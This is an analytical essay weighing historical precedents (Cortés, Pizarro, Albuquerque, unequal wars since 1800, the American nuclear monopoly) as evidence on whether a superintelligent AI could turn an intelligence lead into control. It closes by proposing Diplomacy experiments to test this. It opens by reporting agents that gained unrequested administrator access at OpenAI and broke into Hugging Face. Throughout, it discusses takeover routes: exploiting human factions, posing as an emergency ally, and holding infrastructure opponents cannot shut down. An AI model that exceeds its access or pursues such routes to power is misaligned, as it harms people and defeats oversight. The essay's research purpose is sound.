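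The break-in at OpenAI also makes the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between rival states look more feasible. In July 2026, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster there without anybody asking them to. A rival government might deliberately use agents of similar ability to do the same.

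## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Writers on AI often treat the Spanish conquests in the Americas as the closest precedent for an AI takeover. In the early sixteenth century, small parties of Spaniards entered the capitals of the two largest empires in the Americas. Spain went on to rule both regions for about three centuries, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI did not keep their access for long.

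In the post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argues against the idea that an AI system starting out in a laboratory could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. He says the three conquerors succeeded with a tiny share of the world's resources and somewhat better weapons than their enemies, even though they knew little about the places they attacked and feuded constantly among themselves. Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he based the post on Wikipedia articles. A few months later, in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had read some history books and had not changed his mind.

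### Mexico

By Kokotajlo's figures, Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way there, Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily. Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and gave orders through him.

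This arrangement collapsed within a year. The expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's own came to arrest him. He marched back to the coast, defeated it and recruited the survivors, but returned to a city in revolt. The emperor died, and the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses.

Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs, and built a coalition there. For the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. So about 99% of the army that took Tenochtitlan was local. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

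### Peru

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was much larger than the Aztecs', but it was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war, and the emperor, Atahualpa, had only just defeated his brother. Pizarro got a meeting by promising that he came in peace. He then ambushed the emperor's retinue, took Atahualpa hostage and spent months giving orders through him. The Spaniards then killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco.

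The Spaniards ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, until he escaped and led a rebellion. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves. Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish control to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

In both empires, the Spaniards seized the ruler quickly but took decades to control everyone else. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk points out that the Spaniards didn't speak the local languages at first, so they left local rulers in place and used the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Some peoples stayed outside Spanish control much longer. The last independent Maya kingdom, in what is now Guatemala, fell in 1697.

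### How much disease explains

In the discussion below his post, Kokotajlo argues that disease had fairly little to do with Cortés's victory, although many people would credit these conquests to smallpox and other European diseases, to which Native Americans had no immunity. Smallpox reached central Mexico with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after he had already taken the emperor hostage. It killed his allies as well as his enemies, and the Aztecs still defended their capital with a very large army. In Peru, the epidemic came before Pizarro and may have killed the previous emperor, and so started the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

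Kokotajlo allows that disease might have helped the Spaniards dominate the region after Tenochtitlan fell. This concession matters because keeping control is harder than winning a battle. Epidemics killed most of the native population over the following century, while settlers kept arriving from Spain. This left the allies whom the Spaniards had betrayed much less able to respond. The conquistadors had not planned any of this, so it can't count as a result of their skill.

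### Albuquerque's ports

Kokotajlo's third case, Afonso de Albuquerque's conquests around the Indian Ocean, did not depend on disease. Albuquerque governed Portugal's possessions in Asia and usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies had much larger armies and sometimes more cannon. In 1506 he helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the ocean's strategic ports so that nobody else could trade there. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, often with help from local allies.

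Albuquerque had not completed this plan by 1513, although Kokotajlo writes that he had. That year he attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and the defenders drove him off. His rivals could still send spices to Europe through the Red Sea.

Controlling a port is also much less than controlling a country. *The First World Empire*, a collection of historians' essays, includes a chapter by Roger Lee de Jesus on Portuguese warfare in Asia. According to a review in Resenha Crítica, any military advantage the Portuguese had in western India in the sixteenth century did not let them take and hold large territories. Europeans built large land empires only in the Americas, where disease was more decisive than military superiority, according to StrategyPage's review of another book on the period. Albuquerque's success shows that a small force could win without an epidemic, but he won far less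 control than Cortés or Pizarro. He had not set out to conquer whole empires, so the comparison can't show whether he could have.

### What historians dispute

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the book StrategyPage was reviewing, the political scientist Jason Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over other civilisations before the late eighteenth century. His article *Myths of military revolution* points out that European expeditions overseas lacked the gunpowder tactics and large state armies that changed war in Europe. He attributes European expansion mainly to local allies and to the Europeans' deference to powerful Asian and African states.

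In Asia and Africa, Europeans could usually trade only with the goodwill of rulers such as the Mughal and Chinese emperors, Sarah Kinkel (2019) explains in her review of *Empires of the Weak*. They did send large professional armies against the Ottoman Empire in North Africa and Eastern Europe, but they lost more often than they won. They dominated at sea partly because the great land powers were largely indifferent to naval war and trade, according to a review in the New York Journal of Books.

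If Sharman is right, the Portuguese gained control over the sea, which the strongest states in Asia cared little about, as the resistance view would predict. But "by default" understates what the Portuguese did. In 1509 they had to defeat a combined Egyptian and Indian fleet off Diu, in western India, so some of their rivals cared enough about the sea to fight for it together.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall disputes the usual story about Mexico and Peru, that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. He emphasises how heavily the Spaniards relied on black and native allies. Publishers Weekly's review of the book calls the conquest "a civil war between natives" in many respects.

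### Did skill win the allies?

In the discussion below Grace's reading guide, a commenter objected that far more than a few hundred men defeated the Aztecs and Incas, because many local rebels joined the Spaniards. Kokotajlo doesn't deny that the Spaniards needed allies, but he thinks winning them was part of the Spaniards' skill. He replied that an AI system would have such help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

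In his talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process. People obey a ruler partly because they expect everyone else to obey, so a newcomer has to look like a better bet than the rival claimants. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle. He says that, on paper, he would have expected the Spaniards to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, but they defeated empires about 10,000 times bigger. A commenter replied, and Kokotajlo agreed, that the size of the empires is a poor measure of the Spaniards' advantage. If each conquest makes the next one easier, a small edge may be enough to start the process, and the result then depends mostly on how much there is to conquer.

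This process has always stopped before anyone ruled the whole world. Another commenter estimates that premodern empires rarely grew much beyond 60 million people, and that the Mongols reached about 110 million before splitting in a war of succession. Kokotajlo suggests that distance and language barriers make large empires harder to run. An AI system that could communicate instantly in every language might be able to expand further.

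To separate skill from weapons, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better. He concludes that the Spaniards had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports in Africa. The Aztecs and Incas had no experience with invaders from overseas.

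A commenter on the talk, citing Restall, points out that the region's peoples were already looking for partners against the strongest local power, so the Spaniards did not have to persuade them to want allies. The Aztecs' enemies were balancing when they joined a few hundred strangers against the empire that had threatened them for decades. Their choice was reasonable in 1519 but turned out to be disastrous. This supports the conversion view, because a superintelligent actor that seemed weak might also benefit from other people's efforts to balance against a rival. It also suggests that any well-armed newcomers might have found allies in Mexico, even with poor diplomacy.

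Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' feuds in the same way. He credits Spanish cunning in part, "but mostly other things". One of these may have been that nobody in the Americas could attack Spain. If an expedition failed, Spain lost little and another could follow, while the Aztecs and Incas had to defeat every one.

He also claims that his conclusion would be even stronger if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning or experience. That would strengthen the claim that a small force can sometimes conquer a large empire. But it would also mean that cunning didn't explain these conquests, so they would provide little evidence of what a lead in intelligence could achieve.

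### Attempts that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose his cases to fit his argument. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar conquerors around the same time, and found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching online. But he was looking for another success, and he would probably have found one even if very few such expeditions succeeded. Asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too.

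Other expeditions failed because people defeated them. The table lists some setbacks for Spanish and Portuguese forces that had weapons similar to those of the successful conquerors, and often more men.

| Expedition or war | Size of the force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque at Aden, 1513 | More than 1,000 | The defenders drove him off |
| Francisco Hernández de Córdoba in Yucatán, 1517 | About 100 | Maya warriors killed about half his men, and he died of his wounds |
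| Pánfilo de Narváez in Florida, 1528 | About 300 marched inland | Four survivors reached Mexico City eight years later |
| Hernando de Soto in what is now the southeastern United States, 1539–43 | More than 600, with over 200 horses | De Soto died, about half his men returned, and Spain gained no territory |
| Spain against the Mapuche of southern Chile, from 1550 | A series of armies | The Mapuche killed two governors, drove the Spaniards from their southern towns and stayed independent until the 1880s |
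| Portugal at Alcácer Quibir in Morocco, 1578 | About 17,000 | The Moroccans killed the king and killed or captured most of his army |

De Soto's failure is a problem for the explanation from experience. He had been one of Pizarro's captains, and he returned to the Americas with more than three times as many men as Pizarro had taken to Peru. He also used the same method, taking chiefs hostage to get food and porters. But the region he crossed was divided into many chiefdoms, and each hostage gave him power over only one. In 1540 one of these hostages, Tascalusa, led him into an ambush in which he lost men, horses and most of his supplies.

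Narváez, too, was an experienced conquistador. He had helped conquer Cuba and had led the force that Cortés defeated on the Mexican coast. In Florida he found no empire to seize and not enough food.

The Mapuche had no emperor to take hostage, and they learned from the Spaniards. Lautaro, who led them when they killed the first governor in 1553, had been that governor's servant and knew how the Spaniards used horses. Within a few decades the Mapuche had their own cavalry. The Spaniards' advantage in experience therefore lasted only until the Mapuche had gained some too.

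In Morocco, the Portuguese allied with a deposed sultan, exploiting a local dispute as Cortés and Pizarro had. But the Moroccans already knew European methods of war and had plenty of firearms, so local allies were not enough.

These cases suggest that the Spaniards did best against large, centralised empires, where they could use an existing chain of command. That is worrying for modern states, which are highly centralised. An AI system that controlled a government's communications might not need to take its leader hostage. But the world as a whole is more like the region de Soto crossed, with many governments that don't take orders from each other.

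### What a fair base rate would need

The base rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If we take Kokotajlo's guess of six to twelve failed parties and add Cortés and Pizarro, the success rate in the Americas is between 14% and 25%. If we count only expeditions that reached a major empire, it is 100%, from two cases. The broader count includes men who starved before they found anyone to conquer, while the narrower one leaves out the Mapuche because they did not have an empire, although the lack of one may be why they were so hard to conquer.

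A fair count would select expeditions by a rule that doesn't depend on how they ended, such as including every armed party of at least 100 people that set out to subdue a foreign population between 1492 and 1600. It would then define success, for example as collecting tribute from most of that population for fifty years. Debates about European conquest have often neglected whole regions. The historian Miguel Geraldes Rodrigues points out that one of them is West Central Africa, where the Portuguese fought the kingdoms of Kongo and Ndongo.

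The count would also need a measure of each side's advantage that did not depend on who won. Even specialists find this difficult. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, the historian Tonio Andrade examines two prominent attempts to measure military effectiveness across the world. He finds both inadequate because they rely on older stories of Western superiority that historians have since challenged.

Even a complete list of expeditions would leave out conquests that were proposed but never attempted. In 1586 Spanish officials in Manila proposed conquering China, but Spain never tried. If planners usually reject the most hopeless schemes, the success rate among real attempts will be higher than if every proposal had been tried. The successes also weren't independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés.

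Choosing a comparison is even harder for superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects possible reference classes for the risk but accepts that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

### A longer list of conquerors

James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), an essay written with extensive help from AI, collects historical parallels for thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong. Its section on takeover includes the three Iberian conquests, the Norman conquest of England, the Manchu conquest of China and the rise of the British East India Company. Miller chose precedents in which a similar pattern had already caused serious harm, so we can't use his list to estimate how often such attempts fail. When a reader suggested including successful defences, Miller agreed that they would have made the article stronger.

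The list still helps show how small groups succeed. The Manchus entered China in 1644 because a Ming general who needed help against rebels let them through a pass in the Great Wall. Miller suggests that an AI system could likewise gain power as an emergency ally and then prove impossible to remove. The East India Company is the best counterexample to the claim that Europeans needed disease to conquer large territories. It began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India through battles, alliances and the right to collect taxes. But its conquests took about a century, and Indian soldiers did most of the fighting.

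Some of Miller's other examples support the resistance view. He cites Napoleon as a strategist few rivals could match, but notes that an enormous coalition eventually removed him. He also cites Julius Caesar, whom Roman senators assassinated.

### From conquistadors to a lead in intelligence

Selective choice of cases weakens Kokotajlo's main claim less than it would weaken an estimate of how often takeovers succeed. He claims only that a small force can occasionally take over a large region quickly, and a few real examples are enough to establish that. They also show that a conqueror need not start out stronger than everyone else combined. But we can't infer from them how likely a takeover is, or whether greater intelligence would make it more likely.

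The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. If their advantage was experience, applying the conquests to AI requires assuming that intelligence can replace experience. Kokotajlo thinks it might, because a superhuman AI system should be good at learning, as the conquistadors were when they worked out local politics along the way. But the defenders could learn too, and the Mapuche had decades to do so. An AI system that learned much faster than people might win before they adapted.

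These conquests are modest evidence for the conversion view. If such cases had a probability of 0.9 on the conversion view and 0.7 on the resistance view, they would raise belief in the conversion view from 50% to about 56%. This calculation doesn't account for the differences between the sixteenth century and a contest with AI, which are large. For example, the Aztecs had never heard of Spain, while governments and companies have been discussing AI takeover for years.

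The conquerors also didn't keep control for long. Other Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541. Cortés lost the government of Mexico to royal officials within a few years, and in 1535 the king sent a viceroy to rule it. Kokotajlo describes the conquistadors as something like non-state entities conquering states, which fairly describes the fighting. But lasting control went to the Spanish crown, which had millions of subjects and could send more ships every year. To keep control, an AI system would need an equivalent of those ships, such as factories and data centres that its opponents could not shut down.

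## Wars and nuclear threats by much stronger states

Political scientists have counted the wars fought since 1800 between very unequal opponents, a broader record than the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. The much stronger side usually won, but less often over time, and it was better at seizing things than at making people obey.

### Two hundred unequal wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. If that side was still at least five times as strong as its opponent, he counted the war as asymmetric. Multiplying the two numbers exaggerates the gap, so a country with a little more than three times its opponent's population and three times its soldiers would count as five times as strong, even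 after the halving.

The article lists 197 such wars. In a 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft extended the list to 200 and found that the strong side won 71.5% of them. That share fell from each half-century to the next.

| Period | Wars | Won by the strong side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |

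Arreguín-Toft included wars regardless of who won, but he left out cases where the weak state gave way without fighting, as Czechoslovakia did when German troops marched into Prague in March 1939. Strong states therefore probably get their way more often than his figures suggest.

Newer datasets could fill some of the gaps. Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft (2022) listed almost 400 American military interventions since 1776, many of them too small to count as wars. *Strategies and Tactics in Armed Conflict* describes in detail how governments and foreign armies fought in 197 internal conflicts between 1945 and 2013.

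### Who counted as strong

Arreguín-Toft's measure of strength leaves out technology, where a superintelligent actor would be most likely to lead. His appendix lists the Second Opium War, the 1884–85 war between China and France, and the 1894–95 war between China and Japan as failures of the strong side. China came off worse in all three, so it must have been counted as the strong side because of its enormous population, although its "weak" opponents had better ships, guns and training. The appendix also lists the Six-Day War of 1967 as a failure of the strong, although Israel took less than a week to defeat a coalition with many times its population.

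Some weak states therefore won because their skill and technology overcame greater numbers, as the conversion view would predict. These wars do not fit the usual picture of guerrillas wearing down a more advanced army. They need to be excluded before the 28.5% failure rate can count as evidence that advanced states struggle to convert their advantages.

Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the strong side. This suits a study of control, because a strong state that fights to a draw has not got what it demanded. But the weak side won outright less often than one might conclude from the table.

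### Matched and mismatched strategies

To explain why the strong lose, Arreguín-Toft divides strategies into direct ones, which aim to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which aim to break the enemy's will. A weak side fights indirectly through guerrilla warfare, which avoids pitched battles, and a strong side through what he calls barbarism, such as killing civilians or bombing towns of no military value.

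If both sides fight directly, or both fight indirectly, the weak side has no protection from the strong side's greater resources and should lose quickly. If one fights directly and the other indirectly, the war should drag on until the strong side gives up. The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, while the weak side won 63% of those in which their approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7.

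The second percentage rests on only 22 wars in the appendix, those in which the two sides' approaches differed. The weak side won 14 of them. The strong side also failed in 35 wars where the approaches matched, which it should have won according to the theory. The coding is also inconsistent. Arreguín-Toft writes in a footnote that he counted Vietnam as mismatched, but he lists it as matched in the appendix.

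Mismatched strategies also cannot explain much of the decline in the table. They rose from 5.9% of asymmetric wars in 1800–49 to 22.2% in 1950–98. But if the strong side wins 76% of matched wars and 37% of mismatched ones, this rise would account for only about six points of the 39-percentage-point fall in its overall success rate.

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 for *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), and argue that states became less successful against insurgents because their armies came to rely on vehicles. Modern mechanised armies, they argue, have less contact with local people than nineteenth-century armies did, so their soldiers find it harder to tell fighters from civilians and to reward or punish the right people.

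A superintelligent advantage might help an actor choose the right strategy and tell fighters from civilians. Arreguín-Toft argues that every strategy has an ideal counter, so an actor that could predict its opponent's strategy would win more often. Identifying fighters depends partly on information, and an AI system that could listen to every phone call in every language would have much more information than a soldier in an armoured vehicle.

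But a state that chooses the right strategy may still lack the army to carry it out. The United States had trained and equipped its forces to fight the Soviet Union in Europe, and could not quickly make them good at fighting guerrillas. North Vietnam had one force for conventional battles and another for guerrilla war, so it could switch between them. The AI leader in Aschenbrenner's scenario would have less trouble switching if its factories could build a different army in weeks.

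### Unequal resolve

An older explanation is that the weak side wants to win more than the strong side does. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), Andrew Mack argued that a weak state fights for its survival, while a strong state fighting far from home does not. If the war drags on, the strong state's voters, or rivals within its ruling elite, force its leaders to stop. Mack's argument is an example of lack of will, one of Baldwin's two explanations for why strong actors fail.

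Vietnam seems to fit Mack's theory well. In 1965 the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its troops. On Arreguín-Toft's measure, which includes both sides' allies, the American side was 53 times as strong. Three years of bombing did not persuade the North to stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. Arreguín-Toft judges that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but that the North's leaders expected American voters to force a withdrawal and were prepared to wait. He may overstate the American success, since the North was able to launch a large conventional offensive in 1972.

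Arreguín-Toft accepts that American voters ended the Vietnam War, but he doubts that the North's resolve came from its weakness and attributes it instead to nationalism and anger at the bombing. He also argues that strong states often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital, as the United States did when it came to see Vietnam as a test of its credibility. Strong states also lost more often after 1950 than before, which should not have happened if unequal power always produced unequal resolve.

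Whether the United States could have won in Vietnam by being more ruthless matters for AI. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, concluded in 1967 that North Vietnam might have a breaking point, but that reaching it would require something close to genocide. American leaders also feared that using more force would bring China into the war. Mack's theory would not apply to an AI system with no voters and no scruples, but such a system would still face the risk of a powerful neighbour joining the war.

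Arreguín-Toft believes that brutality can defeat guerrillas but "invariably backfires" when the aim is lasting political control. In 1957, the French used torture to win the Battle of Algiers. News of the torture strengthened opposition in France and resistance in Algeria, and France left five years later. But his account of Russia's war in the Caucasus is a counterexample. The Russians deforested much of Chechnya to deprive its defenders of cover, resistance collapsed in 1859, and Russia has ruled the region for most of the time since. The historical record therefore gives little reason to expect that an actor with no scruples would fail to keep control.

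### Seizing and compelling

Political scientist Patricia Sullivan distinguishes between aims a strong state can achieve by force alone and aims that depend on the target's cooperation. According to *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a Scholars Strategy Network profile of her research, interventions by major powers succeeded 75% of the time and lasted an average of 15 months when force alone was enough. When the aim required the target's compliance, interventions achieved their main aim less than half the time and lasted an average of 36 months.

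In the University of Georgia's *Power play*, Sullivan cites driving Saddam Hussein's army out of Kuwait in 1991 and overthrowing his government in 2003 as aims that force could achieve. But ending the sectarian violence that followed and building support for the new government required Iraqis to cooperate.

In 2001, the United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months. Twenty years later, the Taliban retook Kabul before the last American soldier had left. *Are We at War?* describes this outcome as an American defeat.

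Sullivan and Michael Koch also studied 126 uses of force by great powers since the Second World War. According to World Politics Review's *Under the Influence*, force almost always worked when a great power wanted to overthrow a government or defend an ally, but less than a third of the time when it wanted to impose a political settlement.

These comparisons do not prove that the need for compliance caused the failures. Aims that need compliance may also be more ambitious in other ways. Governments sometimes adopt such aims only after achieving an easier one, as in Iraq. The same war can then count as a quick success or a long failure, depending on which aim the researcher treats as the main one.

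Sullivan argues that strong states are more likely to enter long, unsuccessful wars when they cannot tell in advance what it will take to win. A government can estimate fairly well what it takes to destroy an army, but it is much harder to estimate how much suffering a population will accept before it gives in. Better forecasts would reduce these mistakes, partly because a government would decide not to fight some wars. Its success rate would then rise even though it had no more control than before.

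A superintelligent actor's prospects therefore depend partly on what it needs. It could take money, computing power and territory by force or theft. But it would need compliance for as long as people ran the power stations, repaired the machines and dug the mines, because workers can strike, leave or do their jobs badly. The robots that Aschenbrenner imagines would let it use force in many cases where it would otherwise need compliance. Thorough surveillance would also help to some extent, since a ruler who can find every organiser needs less consent from everybody else. Until the robots existed, though, the actor would still need compliance, and major powers that needed it have failed more than half the time.

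This record favours the resistance view, though not strongly. If the record were 65% likely under the conversion view and 85% likely under the resistance view, it would lower belief in the conversion view from 50% to about 43%. The shift should be smaller when the evidence is applied to superintelligence, because the strong states in these wars had more soldiers, money and weapons than their opponents but were not more intelligent.

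### Do threats work?

A strong state can also try to get compliance by making a threat instead of fighting. Sechser (2011) built a dataset of these "compellent" threats in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. He and Matthew Fuhrmann analyze more than 200 compellent threats in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion. They find that states with nuclear weapons had no more success with such threats than other states, even when they had more nuclear weapons than their opponents.

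Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats are hard to believe when the state making them is not fighting for survival. The condemnation and other consequences of using the weapon would outweigh the benefit of a border change or a new trade policy. A superintelligent actor might avoid this problem if it could invent ways to punish an opponent precisely and with few consequences for itself.

Other researchers have found that nuclear weapons do help in crises. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against states without nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that when both sides had nuclear weapons, the side with the larger arsenal won more often.

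These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers count different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann count explicit demands for an opponent to change its behaviour. Beardsley, Asal and Kroenig count which side achieved its aims in a crisis, which a state can do by keeping what it already has. Kroenig's sample is also small, with 52 observations from 20 crises, and he counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side.

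Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, take a position between the two. They find that nuclear compellence has succeeded about 30% of the time. They expect that being able to inflict much more nuclear damage than an opponent helps a state succeed, but only if the two sides had not already taken that advantage into account when the crisis began.

None of these studies can easily account for cases where a weaker state complies without being threatened. In 1947, for example, Finland turned down Marshall Plan aid to avoid angering the Soviet Union, which did not need to issue an ultimatum. If the strongest states usually get their way like this, they will mostly threaten unusually stubborn opponents, and a low success rate for those threats would be weak evidence of how much control they have.

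### When more power makes others resist

Being stronger can also make a threat less effective. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that a weak state may refuse a small demand because it expects a larger one to follow. A very strong opponent cannot easily make a convincing promise to stop, since nothing would prevent it from demanding more. A superintelligent actor would have an even greater problem, unless it could invent a guarantee that people who did not trust it would accept. Payne suggested that a similar worry, about reputation, might explain why his models made no concessions.

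In *Power, Capabilities, and Paradoxical Conflict Outcomes* (1989), Zeev Maoz studied how gaining resources can reduce an actor's control over outcomes. A well-known voting puzzle shows how this is possible. Three people vote on options A, B and C, and one of them, the chair, breaks ties. The chair prefers A, then B, then C. The second member prefers B, then C, then A, and the third prefers C, then A, then B.

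The chair will vote for A, since a three-way split then produces A. The second member knows this and likes A least, so she votes for C with the third member instead of voting for B and causing a tie. The chair's extra power has led to C, the result the chair likes least. Reasoning better would not help, because everyone in the example already reasons perfectly. To do better, the chair would have to give up the tie-breaking vote or change what the others want.

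### Four years with the only atomic bomb

Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let its owner win everyday international disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. The United States had such a monopoly from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The US government has since declassified the bomb figures in the table.

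| Year | American bombs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Japan surrenders |
| 1946 | 9 | The United States proposes the Baruch Plan |
| 1947 | 13 | Communists win a rigged election in Poland |
| 1948 | 50 | Communists take over Czechoslovakia, and the Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | The blockade ends, and the Soviet Union tests a bomb |

The United States was less ready for nuclear war than these figures suggest. A crew needed about two days to assemble a bomb, and in 1948 the air force had only about thirty aircraft that could drop one.

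Japan surrendered at the start of the American nuclear monopoly, within a week of the bombing of Nagasaki, and then accepted almost seven years of occupation with very little resistance. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to this apparent success for coercion. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the week of the bombings, and American forces had already destroyed most of Japan's fleet and burned many of its cities. The United States also let the emperor keep his throne, which mattered a great deal to Japan's leaders.

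The Soviet Union conceded much less. It set up communist governments across Eastern Europe during these four years, against American wishes. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the plan failed. Stalin had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb as fast as they could.

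In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin, hoping to make the Western powers abandon their plans for a separate West German state. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. Planes of this type had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade. The American monopoly on atomic weapons did not deter him from starting the blockade. It may have deterred him from shooting down the supply planes, but nobody knows whether he would have shot them down without it.

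### Out of reach, or not sought?

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly to gain control. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's attempt to build one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, privately urged the Americans to tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities destroyed.

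Truman did not follow this advice. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Truman kept the bombs under civilian control and told his advisers that they were not like other military weapons, because they killed women and children. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to give up its monopoly in return for safeguards. On this evidence, the United States did not seek control over the Soviet Union, so its failure to gain control is almost no evidence about whether a sole holder of a new weapon could.

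There is also good evidence that the United States could not have gained control. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. But they did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe, and they thought it might even unite the Soviet people behind their government. If they were right, the bombs then available would not have been enough to gain control, even if the American government had wanted it.

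The two explanations are hard to separate because leaders seldom pursue what they believe they cannot get. Truman might have found preventive war more tempting if his officers had promised a quick surrender. The small stockpile made control look impossible, but it was small partly because of choices by a government that was not seeking control. It grew from 13 bombs to 170 in two years once production became a priority and designers found ways to make more bombs from the same material.

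Suppose that a real attempt to gain control through a nuclear monopoly would fail with a probability of 0.3 on the conversion view and 0.7 on the resistance view. If the United States clearly made such an attempt and failed, belief in the conversion view would fall from 50% to 30%. If it never tried, it would not have gained control on either view, so belief would stay at 50%. If there is a 25% chance that it made a real attempt, belief falls to about 47%.

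The nuclear monopoly also differs from a superintelligent advantage because it gave the United States only one new weapon, which could destroy cities but was little use for occupying them. The United States had no comparable lead in aircraft, intelligence or industrial automation that would have let it find and seize Soviet laboratories. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on gaining many such leads at once, and on much faster progress than in the 1940s, when the United States built fewer than 200 bombs during its four-year lead.

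American leaders also did not know how long their lead would last. Soviet spies had passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb. Shortly before the Soviet test, American intelligence still considered 1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. A superintelligent actor would probably have made a better estimate. Knowing that the monopoly was about to end would have strengthened the case for striking early, but it would not have provided the bombs or troops needed for a strike to succeed.

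## Tests that would tell the two views apart

The historical record contains no example of a large gap in intelligence, but researchers could create a small one, vary its size and measure how much control it brings.

### Alliance games against a known AI player

In the Diplomacy games where people knew they faced Cicero, copies of it usually filled several seats. A better test would seat one AI player with six tournament players and tell the six which player is the AI. Researchers would repeat the game with weaker and stronger models and with different handicaps, such as starting with two supply centres instead of three. They would also need to measure each model's ability separately, for example in games without negotiation against a fixed set of programs.

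The numbers in this table are invented to show the shape of the two predictions. A player of average ability would win about 14% of games.

| AI's lead over the experts, in rating points | Games won if the conversion view is right | Games won if the resistance view is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% |
| 200 | 25% | 22% |
| 400 | 40% | 30% |
| 800 | 65% | 33% |
| 1,600 | 85% | 33% |

On both views, a player's win rate rises at first as its lead in skill grows. On the resistance view, the win rate then levels off, because six experts who can see the threat combine against that player. If the conversion view is right, a larger lead should also make up for a larger handicap. On the resistance view, some handicaps should be too large for any lead to overcome.

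The two curves are almost the same for small leads. To have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,500 games at a lead of 200 points but only about 20 at a lead of 800. At $70 per expert per game, the least that Wongkamjan and colleagues paid, the players would cost about $630,000 for 1,500 games and $8,400 for 20. So it makes sense to start with the strongest model available.

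Experts might unite against anyone the organisers called dangerous, so in some games a human champion should replace the AI, and the other players should get the same warning. Researchers could also have six copies of the AI cooperate against a seventh. If the seventh never won, the AI's wins against people would have to come from keeping them divided, which is the ability that matters most here.

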